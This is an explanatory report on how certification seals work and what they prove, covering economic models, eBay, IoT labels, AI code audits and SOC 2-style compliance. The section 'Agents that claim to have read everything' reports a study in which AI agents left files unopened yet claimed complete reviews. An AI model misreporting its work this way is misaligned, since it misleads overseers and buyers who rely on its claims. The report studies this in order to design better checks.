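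The result also depends on buyers believing that unsealed products are worthless. In the model, every seller has the seal, so buyers never see an unsealed product that would disprove this belief. Nobody believes this about invoicing software today. While few products carry the seal, buyers will keep paying about 0.5 for the others, and a seal that every seller can get adds nothing to that price. A pass mark of 0.8 would raise the price of sealed products to 0.9, so a seller would pay up to 0.4 for the seal.

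A new certifier has a commercial reason to be strict, but that reason weakens as buyers start to refuse products without its seal. A certifier's strictness in its early years is therefore weak evidence of how strict it will be once its seal is established.

Sellers in Lizzeri's model also can't change their quality. If a seller could raise its quality from 0.4 to 0.8 by spending 0.2, a seal that everyone gets would give it no reason to do so, since its product would sell for 0.5 either way. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that certifiers have to reveal information to give producers a reason to invest. It also notes that the empty seal has a perverse advantage, since nobody needs to bribe a certifier that passes everyone.

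### When sellers can choose their certifier

Lizzeri also shows that competition can undo his result by leading certifiers to reveal everything. Suppose a rival offers to publish each product's exact quality for a fee of 0.1. A seller at 0.9 keeps 0.8 with the rival and nothing with the certifier that passes everyone, so it switches, as does every other seller above 0.1. The original certifier is left with the worst tenth of the market. Buyers can work this out, so they now pay 0.05 for a product with its seal.

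Bond ratings, by contrast, seem to have got worse as Fitch grew. The difference is probably that in Lizzeri's model certifiers report honestly and buyers know exactly what each seal means, whereas many investors treated AAA ratings from all agencies as equivalent. Competition rewards the stricter certifier only if buyers can tell which certifier is stricter.

Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) starts from the seller's choice. In their earlier draft, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the owner of a product or an idea chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they care about owners and about users. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

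As a rough example in the same units, suppose buyers will adopt a product only if they expect its quality to be at least 0.7, and the seller doesn't yet know how its product will do. A certifier with a pass mark of 0.4 is just strict enough to convince them, since the products that pass average 0.7, and the seller has a 60% chance of passing. A pass mark of 0.8 would also convince them, but the seller's chance would fall to 20%. The seller therefore goes to the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe. If buyers already expected this kind of product to have quality between 0.5 and 1, they wouldn't need convincing, and the seller could pick the most lenient certifier on the market.

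Strong sellers can choose lenient certifiers because they need the credibility less than weak sellers do. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, a study of the bodies that set technical standards. They found that better standards tended to come through bodies that were friendlier to the sponsoring companies and asked them for fewer concessions. A seal whose best-known customers are excellent companies may therefore still have an easy test, because those companies didn't need a hard one.

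In this model, buyers set the pass mark. If the invoicing firm's customers accept any security certificate, the firm will choose the easiest one to get. If they ask for a named seal or for the audit report, the firm has to satisfy whoever issues that seal or report.

### What happened when eBay raised its pass mark

A certifier that has been too lenient may later want to raise its pass mark. If quality is spread evenly, as before, and the same sellers stay in the market, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the prices they get as follows.

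| Seller's quality | Price with a pass mark of 0.5 | Price with a pass mark of 0.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

Raising the pass mark hurts only the sellers who lose the seal. Those who keep it gain because buyers no longer group them with weaker products, and those who never had it gain because the group without a seal now includes some decent products.

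eBay ran something close to this experiment in 2009, when it made its badge for good sellers harder to get. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, used the change to study hundreds of product categories, in some of which the badge became much scarcer than in others. They built a model of how a stricter line changes prices and the spread of quality, and the data supported its predictions.

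The arithmetic above implies that a stricter badge should attract poor sellers, because newcomers start without a badge and the price without one has just risen. It should also attract excellent sellers, who can expect to meet the higher standard and then earn more, while middling sellers no longer have a reason to enter. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found this pattern. More sellers entered the categories where the badge had become harder to get, until the market settled, and they included more very good and very bad sellers. Overall quality rose slightly, and some existing sellers also improved their service to keep the badge.

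A slight rise is a small gain from a change that hurts so many sellers, and a certifier that sells its seal would have more to lose than eBay, which charged no application fee for its badge. Suppose 1,000 firms with quality spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 hold the seal, and the certifier earns $20,000 a year from each. Raising the pass mark to 0.7 removes 400 of them and $8 million of the certifier's $20 million margin. It can't easily recover the money from the other 600, since in this example the seal adds 0.5 to a product's price both before and after the change. The 400 will also complain, and those that scored 0.69 will have a fair point, because an audit can't reliably distinguish 0.69 from 0.71. So it seems wiser to start with a high pass mark than to plan on raising a low one.

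eBay later changed what the badge measured. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), the company believed that the badge relied too much on buyers' feedback, since a courier strike could cost a careful seller its status. In 2016 it dropped most buyer reports from the criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as how they ship. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe the trade-off. Results matter most to buyers, but they depend partly on luck, and sellers may try less hard when luck decides. After the change, sellers improved on the things that the new badge measured.

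Designers of a software seal face the same choice. A seal based on breaches would measure what customers care about, but a careless firm can go years without a breach, and a careful one can suffer a breach through a supplier. A seal based on how fast a firm repairs reported flaws rewards something the firm controls, but the firm will then work on its repair times whether or not slow repairs were its main problem.

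### One mark, several levels or the full result

A certifier that knows a product scored 0.73 could publish the score, assign the product a level or report only that it passed. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label lists the appliance's exact energy use and expected running cost. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keeps the exact results behind a pass confidential.

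*Coarse Grades* argues that publishing exact audit results can leave the public knowing less than a pass mark would, because middling sellers won't volunteer for the audit. Suppose an audit costs a seller 0.4 on the scale used above. If the certifier publishes exact results, only sellers above 0.8 apply. A seller at 0.7 would keep 0.3 after the fee, but would get 0.4 without an audit, because that is what buyers pay on average for products with no result. With a pass mark of 0.5, all sellers in the upper half apply, because they keep 0.35 after the fee with a seal and would get only 0.25 without one. Buyers then learn something about half the market instead of a fifth.

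The pass mark's advantage disappears when audits are cheap. At a cost of 0.1, exact results attract every seller above 0.2, and buyers learn far more from them than from a pass. AI models are making audits cheaper, so the case for publishing only a pass should weaken. Unlike the details behind an energy label, a list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers. A certifier can avoid this by publishing only the number of open flaws at each level of severity until the seller has fixed them, and then publishing the details.

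Levels are a compromise with a drawback. A buyer who sees a lower level may suspect that the product tried for a higher one and failed. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives two reasons why certifiers may not name the applicants they refuse. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of a refusal, and secrecy strengthens a demanding certifier by raising the stigma of a lower-tier seal, since any holder of one might have been rejected by the demanding certifier. A certifier therefore has little commercial reason to volunteer its refusals. A scheme with levels could remove the guesswork by publishing both the level each seller applied for and the level it got.

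### Singapore's four levels

Singapore has labelled consumer devices such as routers and cameras with one to four asterisks since 2020. According to IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020), the first asterisk initially required basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and the second required a design process that took security into account. Manufacturers could get these two levels by submitting a declaration with supporting evidence. For the third, an approved outside laboratory assessed the device's software, and for the fourth, a laboratory attacked the device in a structured test. The government waived its fees for the first year to attract applicants.

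The step from two asterisks to three is different in kind from the others, because that is where somebody other than the manufacturer does the testing. Other governments treat it that way. Finland recognises only levels 3 and 4, because its own label requires tests by independent laboratories, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* lists a German label as equivalent to level 2 in Singapore and the basic level of South Korea's certificate as equivalent to level 3. Shoppers who haven't seen these agreements can't tell from the extra asterisk that the third level is different.

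The requirements behind the levels have also changed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers* now places secure design at level 3, and level 2 requires a product to meet all the mandatory security requirements of international standards. Two asterisks therefore mean something different today than they did in 2020, just as Anthropic's Verified checkmark has changed meaning but looks the same. A careful buyer can look up the product using the registration ID on the label, but printing the year next to the asterisks would make that unnecessary.

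A lab or evaluator copying this design should probably not award stars for declarations. If a seller can earn one star for filling in a form and three for withstanding an attack by outside testers, buyers will assume the form is worth a third as much as the test.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, adopted a single mark in March 2024, which its *Supporting statement* (2024) describes. A device that meets the baseline gets the Cyber Trust Mark, next to a QR code that leads to a public registry with more detail. Shoppers can just look for the mark, or scan the code to find out, for instance, how long the manufacturer promises security updates. An AI lab could easily copy this by showing a pass on its website with a link to the full claim.

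The FCC's labelling programme separates the roles better than most private seals do. An accredited laboratory tests the device, then the manufacturer applies to one of several label administrators, which decides whether to grant the mark. A lead administrator recommends standards and testing procedures. The FCC owns the mark and keeps final control.

The FCC picked UL Solutions, the company behind the UL symbol on electrical goods, as lead administrator of the Cyber Trust Mark. The agency then paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions stepped down that December. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026) adds that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, had withdrawn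 in August, and that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez doubted that the pause was necessary.

The dispute was entirely about the certifier's own ties, since no devices carried the seal yet. It held up the programme for months, and the mark survived because the FCC owned it and could appoint another certifier. But nobody could hand a lab-branded seal to another certifier if a government or a large group of customers lost trust in the lab for reasons unrelated to its audits. Every product carrying the seal would then lose part of what its maker had paid for.

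In April 2026 the FCC chose ioXt Alliance, a nonprofit that certifies connected devices, to recommend the tests (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The government doesn't pay ioXt, and the label administrators share the costs of its work. ioXt also has conditional approval as a label administrator, so it may decide on applications too. An administrator that earned money from each label would have a reason to recommend easy tests. The main safeguards are the FCC's control over the final rules and the presence of other administrators, two more of which got conditional approval in August.

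The FCC asked for public comment on many of the remaining questions in the autumn. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the label's design and placement, the information in the registry, checks on products already on sale, and what should happen when an administrator withdraws. Comments are due by 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labelled products in shops in 2027. The Cyber Trust Mark has a logo, an owner and a new lead administrator, but more than three years after the government announced the programme, it has no final pass mark. As Wiley noted at the end of October, the FCC has yet to settle which security controls a device needs and how laboratories will test for them.

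## Working out what a clean AI audit proves

Once a certifier has settled on a pass mark, it still needs an audit that can show which products meet it. For a security seal, the mark would probably be that the auditors found no serious flaws, or that the seller fixed all the ones they found. How much this proves depends on how many flaws the auditors missed, which is much harder to find out than how many they caught.

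### True positives and missed flaws

Suppose the invoicing program contains ten serious flaws. An AI audit reports five problems, and engineers confirm that four are real. The true positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 80%. The detection rate, the share of real flaws that the audit found, is 40%. The seller benefits from a high true positive rate because its engineers lose time on every false report. Its customers depend on the detection rate because the six flaws the audit missed are still in the program when it receives the seal.

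An audit with no findings has no true positive rate, because there are no findings to check. A lab can truthfully advertise that nearly all of its model's findings are real, but a buyer learns nothing from that about a product with no findings.

Auditors can also raise the share of their reports that are correct by discarding doubtful ones, but they then detect fewer of the real flaws. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a screen for flaws in the skills that AI agents load, and tests a language model as a filter for false alarms. When the model read a few lines around each suspect spot, it kept 90.5% of the real flaws, and 60% of what it kept was real. When it read the whole function, 66.5% of what it kept was real, but it kept only 63.5% of the real flaws.

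*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar drawback. One set-up used three extra agents to debate and filter the first agent's findings. It found only 18 (36%) of 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, while a simpler method found 54% to 60% of them, depending on how many of its reports a reviewer was willing to read.

### What Anthropic publishes

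Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard showed these counts.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

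The true positive rate that Anthropic displays, 94.2%, is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number reviewed. The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic prioritizes the critical and high-severity ones, so the rate may differ for the rest. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' check, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers are overloaded and patches take time, so the small number of patches doesn't mean the other reports were wrong.

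According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positive rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. Anthropic also says that three of the totals fell between October and November because many of the reported findings turned out to duplicate others. It deserves some credit for publishing a correction that lowered its numbers.

The headline figures don't include a detection rate, so the 6,009 confirmed flaws could be most of the serious flaws in the programs Claude searched, or a small fraction of them.

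The best-known outside check also concerns the true positive rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's disclosure ledger, its itemised public list of findings, about five months after the project began in April. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the 91.4% true positive rate Anthropic was then reporting.

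That doubt is weaker than it looks, because many of the withdrawn findings may have been real. Anthropic's glossary says an entry also counts as withdrawn when someone edits its details, since the edit creates a new entry. The mismatch between 421 and 202 is harder to excuse, though Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so it may have been out of date.

Garrity's figures on severity matter more for a seal, because the meaning of a "no serious flaws" pass mark depends on whether Claude or the maintainers decide what is serious. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

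### Clean scans of curl

The best public record of what AI audits miss comes from curl, a program and code library for moving data over the internet that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its maintainers decide which of the reports they receive describe real vulnerabilities, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the reports.

In May 2026 curl received a scan of its 178,000 lines by Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, although he also wrote that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code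 analysers did.

Six weeks later, curl published 18 vulnerabilities with a single release, which Stenberg called a record in his weekly e-mail of 26 June. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security audits, had found six of them. One had been in curl since 2001, so it was in the code that Mythos searched in May.

The clearest case began on August 24, when Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), the maintainers accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and has every reason to present the result favorably, but Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its system, and curl's maintainers decided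 which reports counted as vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has found in curl.

A certifier that relied on either lab's scan would have given curl a seal on 24 August. Within a day, the six low-severity flaws would have proved wrong any buyer who took the seal to mean that curl had no flaws left. The seal would still have been accurate if it had certified only that curl had no known serious flaws.

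In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described real defects, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The share of "real" findings in this batch is therefore 91% or 11%, depending on whether the word means a defect or a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which reduces the share it confirms.

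A low confirmation rate isn't unique to Anthropic. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in a project with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability as of Stenberg's e-mail of 12 June.

Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl. Stenberg expects that any project that has never used AI tools will find a huge number of flaws when it first uses them. If the invoicing firm's first audit found no flaws, it would be sensible to ask whether the audit had worked.

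### How many known flaws models miss

Researchers can measure a model's detection rate directly by testing it on code with known flaws. The 2026 results vary a lot with the kind of flaw and the method.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models of the 4.6 and 4.7 generations on ten small JavaScript programs with 44 listed flaws. The models found 68% to 81% of the flaws. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw even if it pointed to the wrong place. The list came from a scanner that Snyk sells, and it was incomplete. In one program, every model run reported a flaw in the database code that the scanner had missed and that was probably real.

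Logic flaws are harder to find because the code does what the programmer wrote, but the rule itself is wrong. For example, a customer might be able to open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. *Antaeus* (2026) tested a purpose-built audit system on 35 such flaws. The system found 20 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4, while the best rival method found 13. Moving from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 didn't raise the number.

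Models do worse when they can't read the code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) had eight models attack five test applications from the outside. The models covered little of what there was to find until the researchers gave them a method to follow, which raised coverage above 50%.

Some of the better scores may overstate how well models can audit. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), models found 75% to 83% of the flaws that researchers had planted in hardware designs, but they could also access similar code without those flaws. A certifier has only one version to audit, which is much harder than comparing two. *OpenAnt* (2026) raises the related problem that models may have memorised well-known flaws during training.

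On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since most of these tests, and an audit with today's best model would probably find more flaws. A certifier would need to measure how many more before it sold a seal. Curl's experience suggests that such an audit still wouldn't find everything.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

All of these rates apply only if the model looks at the code. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked whether it does. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, five file-review jobs. One was a security audit of a billing service much like the invoicing firm's product. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files and used each agent's action log to determine which files it had opened.

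In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. More capable models did not report these gaps more honestly.

Agents missed 32.4% of the planted defects when they had opened every file and 58.2% when they falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, with evidence for some defects spread over several files, so agents may miss fewer on easier work. They used only five jobs and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Claude's results worse.

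A certifier that writes "an AI model searched the full source code three times" based on the model's report may be publishing something false. It can instead check the log, as Smyth and colleagues did, and publish the share of lines that the model read.

### Website security seals in 2014

Before AI audits, companies such as Norton and McAfee sold seals that websites displayed to assure shoppers that the site was secure. The seals were based on automated scans, usually daily or weekly, and cost from $84 to $2,388 a year. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues tested whether the seals deserved shoppers' trust. They found 8,302 websites carrying seals from ten providers, and more than a third of the sites were shops.

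The researchers built an online shop with 12 planted flaws and signed it up with eight of the ten providers. The other two wanted proof of a real business. Some flaws were basic, such as a page that let a visitor send commands to the database. Others were less common, such as a script that every page loaded from a web address nobody owned any more.

The best of the eight seal providers found 5 of the 11 flaws that applied to its service. Two found none, because their scans only listed open connections and looked for certain files. Half of the providers missed a textbook database flaw. All eight missed four of the 12 flaws, so a shop that bought every seal would still have had those four. Three ordinary, publicly available scanning tools did at least as well as the best seal.

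The team also asked the owners of 1,000 sealed websites for permission to attack the sites, and nine agreed. The testers spent up to eight hours on each site and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. At three of the four shops in the group, they could order goods at prices they chose. One sealed shop failed before any test began, when the apostrophe in "don't" in the researchers' permission request caused a database error. The nine volunteers are not a random sample, but owners who agree to a test may be more careful than those who ignore the request.

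To see whether sealed sites were better run in general, the researchers matched 2,238 of them with unsealed sites of the same type and similar popularity, then compared nine signs of good or bad security practice visible from outside. Six showed no significant difference. Sealed sites more often protected their login cookies from scripts (42% versus 30%), but less often protected their forms against forged requests (6% versus 12%), and were slightly worse at preventing other sites from embedding their pages. These signs don't prove that a site is safe or unsafe, and the matching couldn't account for everything, but the comparison gave shoppers no reason to prefer the sealed sites.

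The study also showed that website owners and intruders could evade the scans, and that a seal's disappearance could point attackers to a vulnerable site.

An AI model that reads source code has access to much more than these scanners did, since they tested sites from the outside and mostly couldn't log in. The 45.5% is therefore a historical figure and not an estimate for AI audits, but it does show what well-known companies in an established market with thousands of paying clients were willing to certify.

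### The chance that nothing is left

A detection rate is of little use to a buyer until it is converted into the chance that the product is clean. Suppose programs like the invoicing firm's start with an average of four serious flaws, and the number per program follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent events with a steady average rate. The audit finds each flaw with the same probability *d*, and the seller fixes everything it finds without adding new flaws. The number of flaws left then also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 4 × (1 − *d*), so the chance that none is left is *e* raised to the power −4 × (1 − *d*).

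| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Average flaws left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No audit | 4 | 2% |
| 45.5% | Best website seal tested by Van Goethem and colleagues | 2.2 | 11% |
| 57% | *Antaeus* on logic flaws | 1.7 | 18% |
| 68% | Smyth and colleagues, when the agent opened every file | 1.3 | 27% |
| 81% | Best model tested by Tal and colleagues | 0.7 | 47% |
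| 90% | Assumed | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | Assumed | 0.04 | 96% |

A 90% detection rate would be an excellent score in any of these tests, but if each product starts with four serious flaws, one sealed product in three still has at least one. To be 95% sure that none is left, a certifier needs to detect about 98.7% of serious flaws, or more than 99.7% if products start with 20. Even at 99%, with four flaws per product, a certifier with 500 sealed products should expect about 20 of them to contain a serious flaw. Its promise that outsiders will find one in fewer than 2% of them, or 10 products, would hold only if outsiders missed at least half.

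Under these assumptions, the number of flaws an audit finds doesn't help predict how many are left, so a program with no findings is as likely to be clean as one with seven flaws found and fixed. In practice the number does matter, because some programs are better made than others. Suppose half of all programs start with an average of one serious flaw and the other half with an average of seven, and the audit finds 90% of the flaws. A program whose first audit finds nothing is almost certainly from the better half and has a 90% chance of being clean. A program with seven flaws found and fixed is almost certainly from the worse half and has only a 50% chance.

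Both programs would get the same seal, so a buyer has good reason to ask how many flaws the first audit found, even though the seller has fixed them all. Sellers will dislike publishing the number because it makes a firm that paid for a thorough audit look worse than one that paid for a superficial audit. A certifier could reduce that problem by publishing the number only for audits that used the same method.

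### Why a second pass adds so little

Repeating the audit is cheap when the auditor is a model. If each pass independently found 90% of the flaws, two passes would find 99%, and the chance of a clean product would rise from 67% to 96%.

Repeated audits by the same model aren't independent, because the model usually finds the flaws it can recognise on the first run and keeps missing the others. Tal and colleagues ran each audit five times with the same model, instructions and code. Of the 158 listed flaws that a model found at least once, it found 134 in all five runs, so repeating the audit could add at most 24. In the largest program, one set-up missed every path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files they shouldn't, in all five runs.

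Suppose that of every 100 serious flaws, a model always finds 88, finds another four half the time, and never finds the other eight. One pass finds 90% on average. A second pass raises that to 91%, rather than the 99% expected if the passes were independent, and the chance of a clean product rises from 67% to 70%. More passes can't raise that chance above 73%.

Repeat runs are more useful for filtering out false alarms. Of the 161 reports that matched nothing on Snyk's list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. A report that appears in only one run deserves a closer look before anyone acts on it, though some of these will be real.

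A different auditor helps more, because it probably has different blind spots. Mythos and Codex Security had both run out of findings in curl when AISLE's system found six more. But different auditors can also share blind spots. For example, four flaws escaped every website seal.

### How a certifier could measure what it misses

A certifier can estimate its detection rate by looking for flaws in random samples of the material its screen ruled out, then scaling up. In the skill-screening study, researchers found a single vulnerable skill in one such sample of 200. From all the samples together, they estimated that the screen had missed about 39 vulnerable skills, which makes its detection rate about 89%, with a plausible range of 83% to 93%. They were looking for a fairly narrow class of coding errors, so that rate is weak evidence of how well the screen would catch logic flaws. The method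 also can't count flaws that the people checking the samples failed to recognise.

For a seal, the equivalent would be to have human experts audit a random sample of products after the model has finished. If the model found 40 serious flaws in those products and the experts found ten more, its detection rate was at most 80%. Gujarat's reformed system paid for repeat visits for a similar purpose. A certifier that already does such checks gets the detection rate at no extra cost.

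Another method uses two auditors instead of an answer key. Suppose one finds nine flaws, the other finds eight, and six appear on both lists. The second auditor found six of the first one's nine, so its detection rate is about two-thirds, and its eight flaws suggest a total of about 12. Together they found 11, so about one remains to be found. This works only if the auditors miss different things. Two runs of the same model might each find nine flaws, with eight in common, which suggests a total of about ten, all of them already found. The estimate would be the same if the program contained ten more flaws that the model can't detect.

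A certifier that publishes a detection rate should therefore state how it measured the rate and on what kind of software. A rate from small JavaScript programs doesn't apply to a bank's payment system.

### When the model wrote the code

Many firms now write software with the same models that would audit it. If the invoicing firm's developers use Claude and the seal comes from an audit by Claude, the auditor has the same blind spots as the model that helped write the code.

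In the example with 100 flaws, suppose the model checks its own code while writing as carefully as it would in an audit. It removes 90 of the flaws before anyone sees the program. The ten that remain are the eight it never recognises and two that it recognises half the time, so on average the audit finds one of them. The model therefore finds 90% of the flaws in other people's code but only 10% of those left in its own.

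The program might still be good. It would start with 0.4 serious flaws on average instead of four, and its chance of being clean would be 67% before the audit and 70% after it. But the seal would add almost no assurance, and the audit would look just like a thorough one. An audit by someone with unrelated blind spots and the same 90% detection rate would raise the chance to 96%. Real models probably check their code less carefully while writing it, so their detection rate on their own code should lie between 10% and 90%.

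A model might also recognise a flaw in its own work but be lenient about it, as a person might. Smyth and colleagues come closest to testing this, though they measured how honestly agents described their own reviews, not whether the agents went easy on code they had written. Most of the agents that had skipped files either denied it or didn't mention it. An agent that overstates how much it has checked is not a reliable source on the quality of its own code.

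The lab also has an interest in a clean result. If Claude wrote the flawed code, a failed audit by Anthropic would publicly criticize a product that Anthropic sells. Repairs raise the same problem if Claude both suggests a fix and confirms that it works.

A certifier can avoid most of this by having human experts or another company's model audit code that its own model wrote, and by testing repairs with an attack on the running program instead of asking a model whether the patch looks right. It would first have to know which model wrote which code. Few small firms keep such records, so the application form should at least ask which coding tools the developers use. The seal's public statement should name those tools and the auditing model.

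## Telling a real test from a paperwork check

Most security certificates that companies buy today come from an auditor checking whether a company follows its own security rules, not from a search for flaws. Suppose the invoicing firm requires a second engineer to approve every change to its code. An auditor can read the rule, ask the head of engineering whether people follow it, look up the approvals for 25 recent changes, or try to release an unapproved change.

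An auditor who only reads a rule and asks about it would probably get the same result even if everyone at the firm ignored the rule. Looking up the approvals or trying to break the rule could show that the firm doesn't follow it, so these are real tests. In checkbox certification, a firm earns its certificate by documenting its controls, and the auditor does little that could reveal a failure.

### How companies earn the four main certificates

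| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over customers' data | Management of security risks | Management of AI | Protection of payment-card data |
| Who writes the rules | AICPA, the US accountants' professional body | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | ISO and IEC | A council that the card companies founded |
| Who picks the auditor | The seller, among licensed accounting firms | The seller, among certification bodies | The seller, among certification bodies | The seller, among approved assessors; many smaller merchants assess themselves |
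| Who sets the scope | The seller | The seller | The seller | The rules, which cover every system that handles card data |
| What the auditor samples | Records showing that controls worked | Records and staff interviews | Records and staff interviews | Systems, settings and records, plus outside scans |
| What the buyer gets | A detailed report, usually in confidence | A short certificate | A short certificate | A short attestation |

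The seller picks the auditor in all four. SOC 2 gives the buyer the most to read. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, says a SOC 2 report comes from an examination by a licensed accountant and gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. A type 1 report, unlike type 2, covers only whether the controls looked well designed on one date. If the invoicing firm has only a type 1 report, a buyer knows that it had a sensible approval rule on 30 June but not whether anyone followed it in July.

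The seller chooses much of what a SOC 2 report covers before the audit begins. A report can cover five categories, but only security is compulsory, according to Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*. The others are availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data correctly. The invoicing firm could leave out processing integrity, and the auditor would then not check whether its invoices add up.

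The seller also writes the list of controls, often with a consultant or a software tool, and the auditor designs the tests for them. The accounting firm AAFCPAs points out in *SOC Reports* (2026) that a control written too broadly is easy to pass and gives little assurance. A company can hardly fail a control such as "We review access to customer data regularly," but it could fail one such as "On the first Monday of each month, the security lead removes the accounts of people who have left" in any month.

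For ISO/IEC 27001, the company chooses which part of its business to certify and writes a statement listing which of the standard's controls it applies. The certification body audits that part in full, makes smaller visits in the next two years and then repeats the full audit. A buyer should read the scope line on the certificate, because a line such as "customer support operations, Leeds office" would mean the auditors had no reason to look at how the firm writes its code.

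ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way but covers how a company manages AI. The auditor might check that someone assesses the risks of each AI system before release. Zeltser notes that the standard targets this management system rather than the behaviour of an AI agent, so a company could hold the certificate and still sell an unsafe agent.

PCI DSS leaves the seller the least room to limit what gets checked. It has 12 requirements, and its scope covers the systems that handle card data, so a seller can't exclude the server that stores card numbers. A seller can shrink the scope by handing all card payments to a payment provider, but then it no longer holds card numbers that thieves could steal.

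PCI DSS also includes a technical test, an external scan of the company's network. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report that independent evaluations found some approved scanning tools didn't consistently detect known flaws. As a result, they say, some firms got certificates despite serious weaknesses. The scanners behind the website seals of 2014 had the same problem.

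### How a certificate becomes a checkbox

Suppose a large customer tells the invoicing firm that it needs a SOC 2 report before it can sign. Firms often start this way, and vendors advertise to them. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the billboards and LED truck that Scytale, a compliance company, ran during New York's tech week in June 2026. Their message was about losing a sale, since a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and the reader didn't have it. The firm now needs the document, and it will look for the quickest way to get one.

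According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of software vendors now sell tools for SOC compliance, and some promise it in weeks or even hours. Many of the tools are useful because they can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically instead of through screenshots. But most of the vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the SOC report, so some refer clients to a network of small firms that can.

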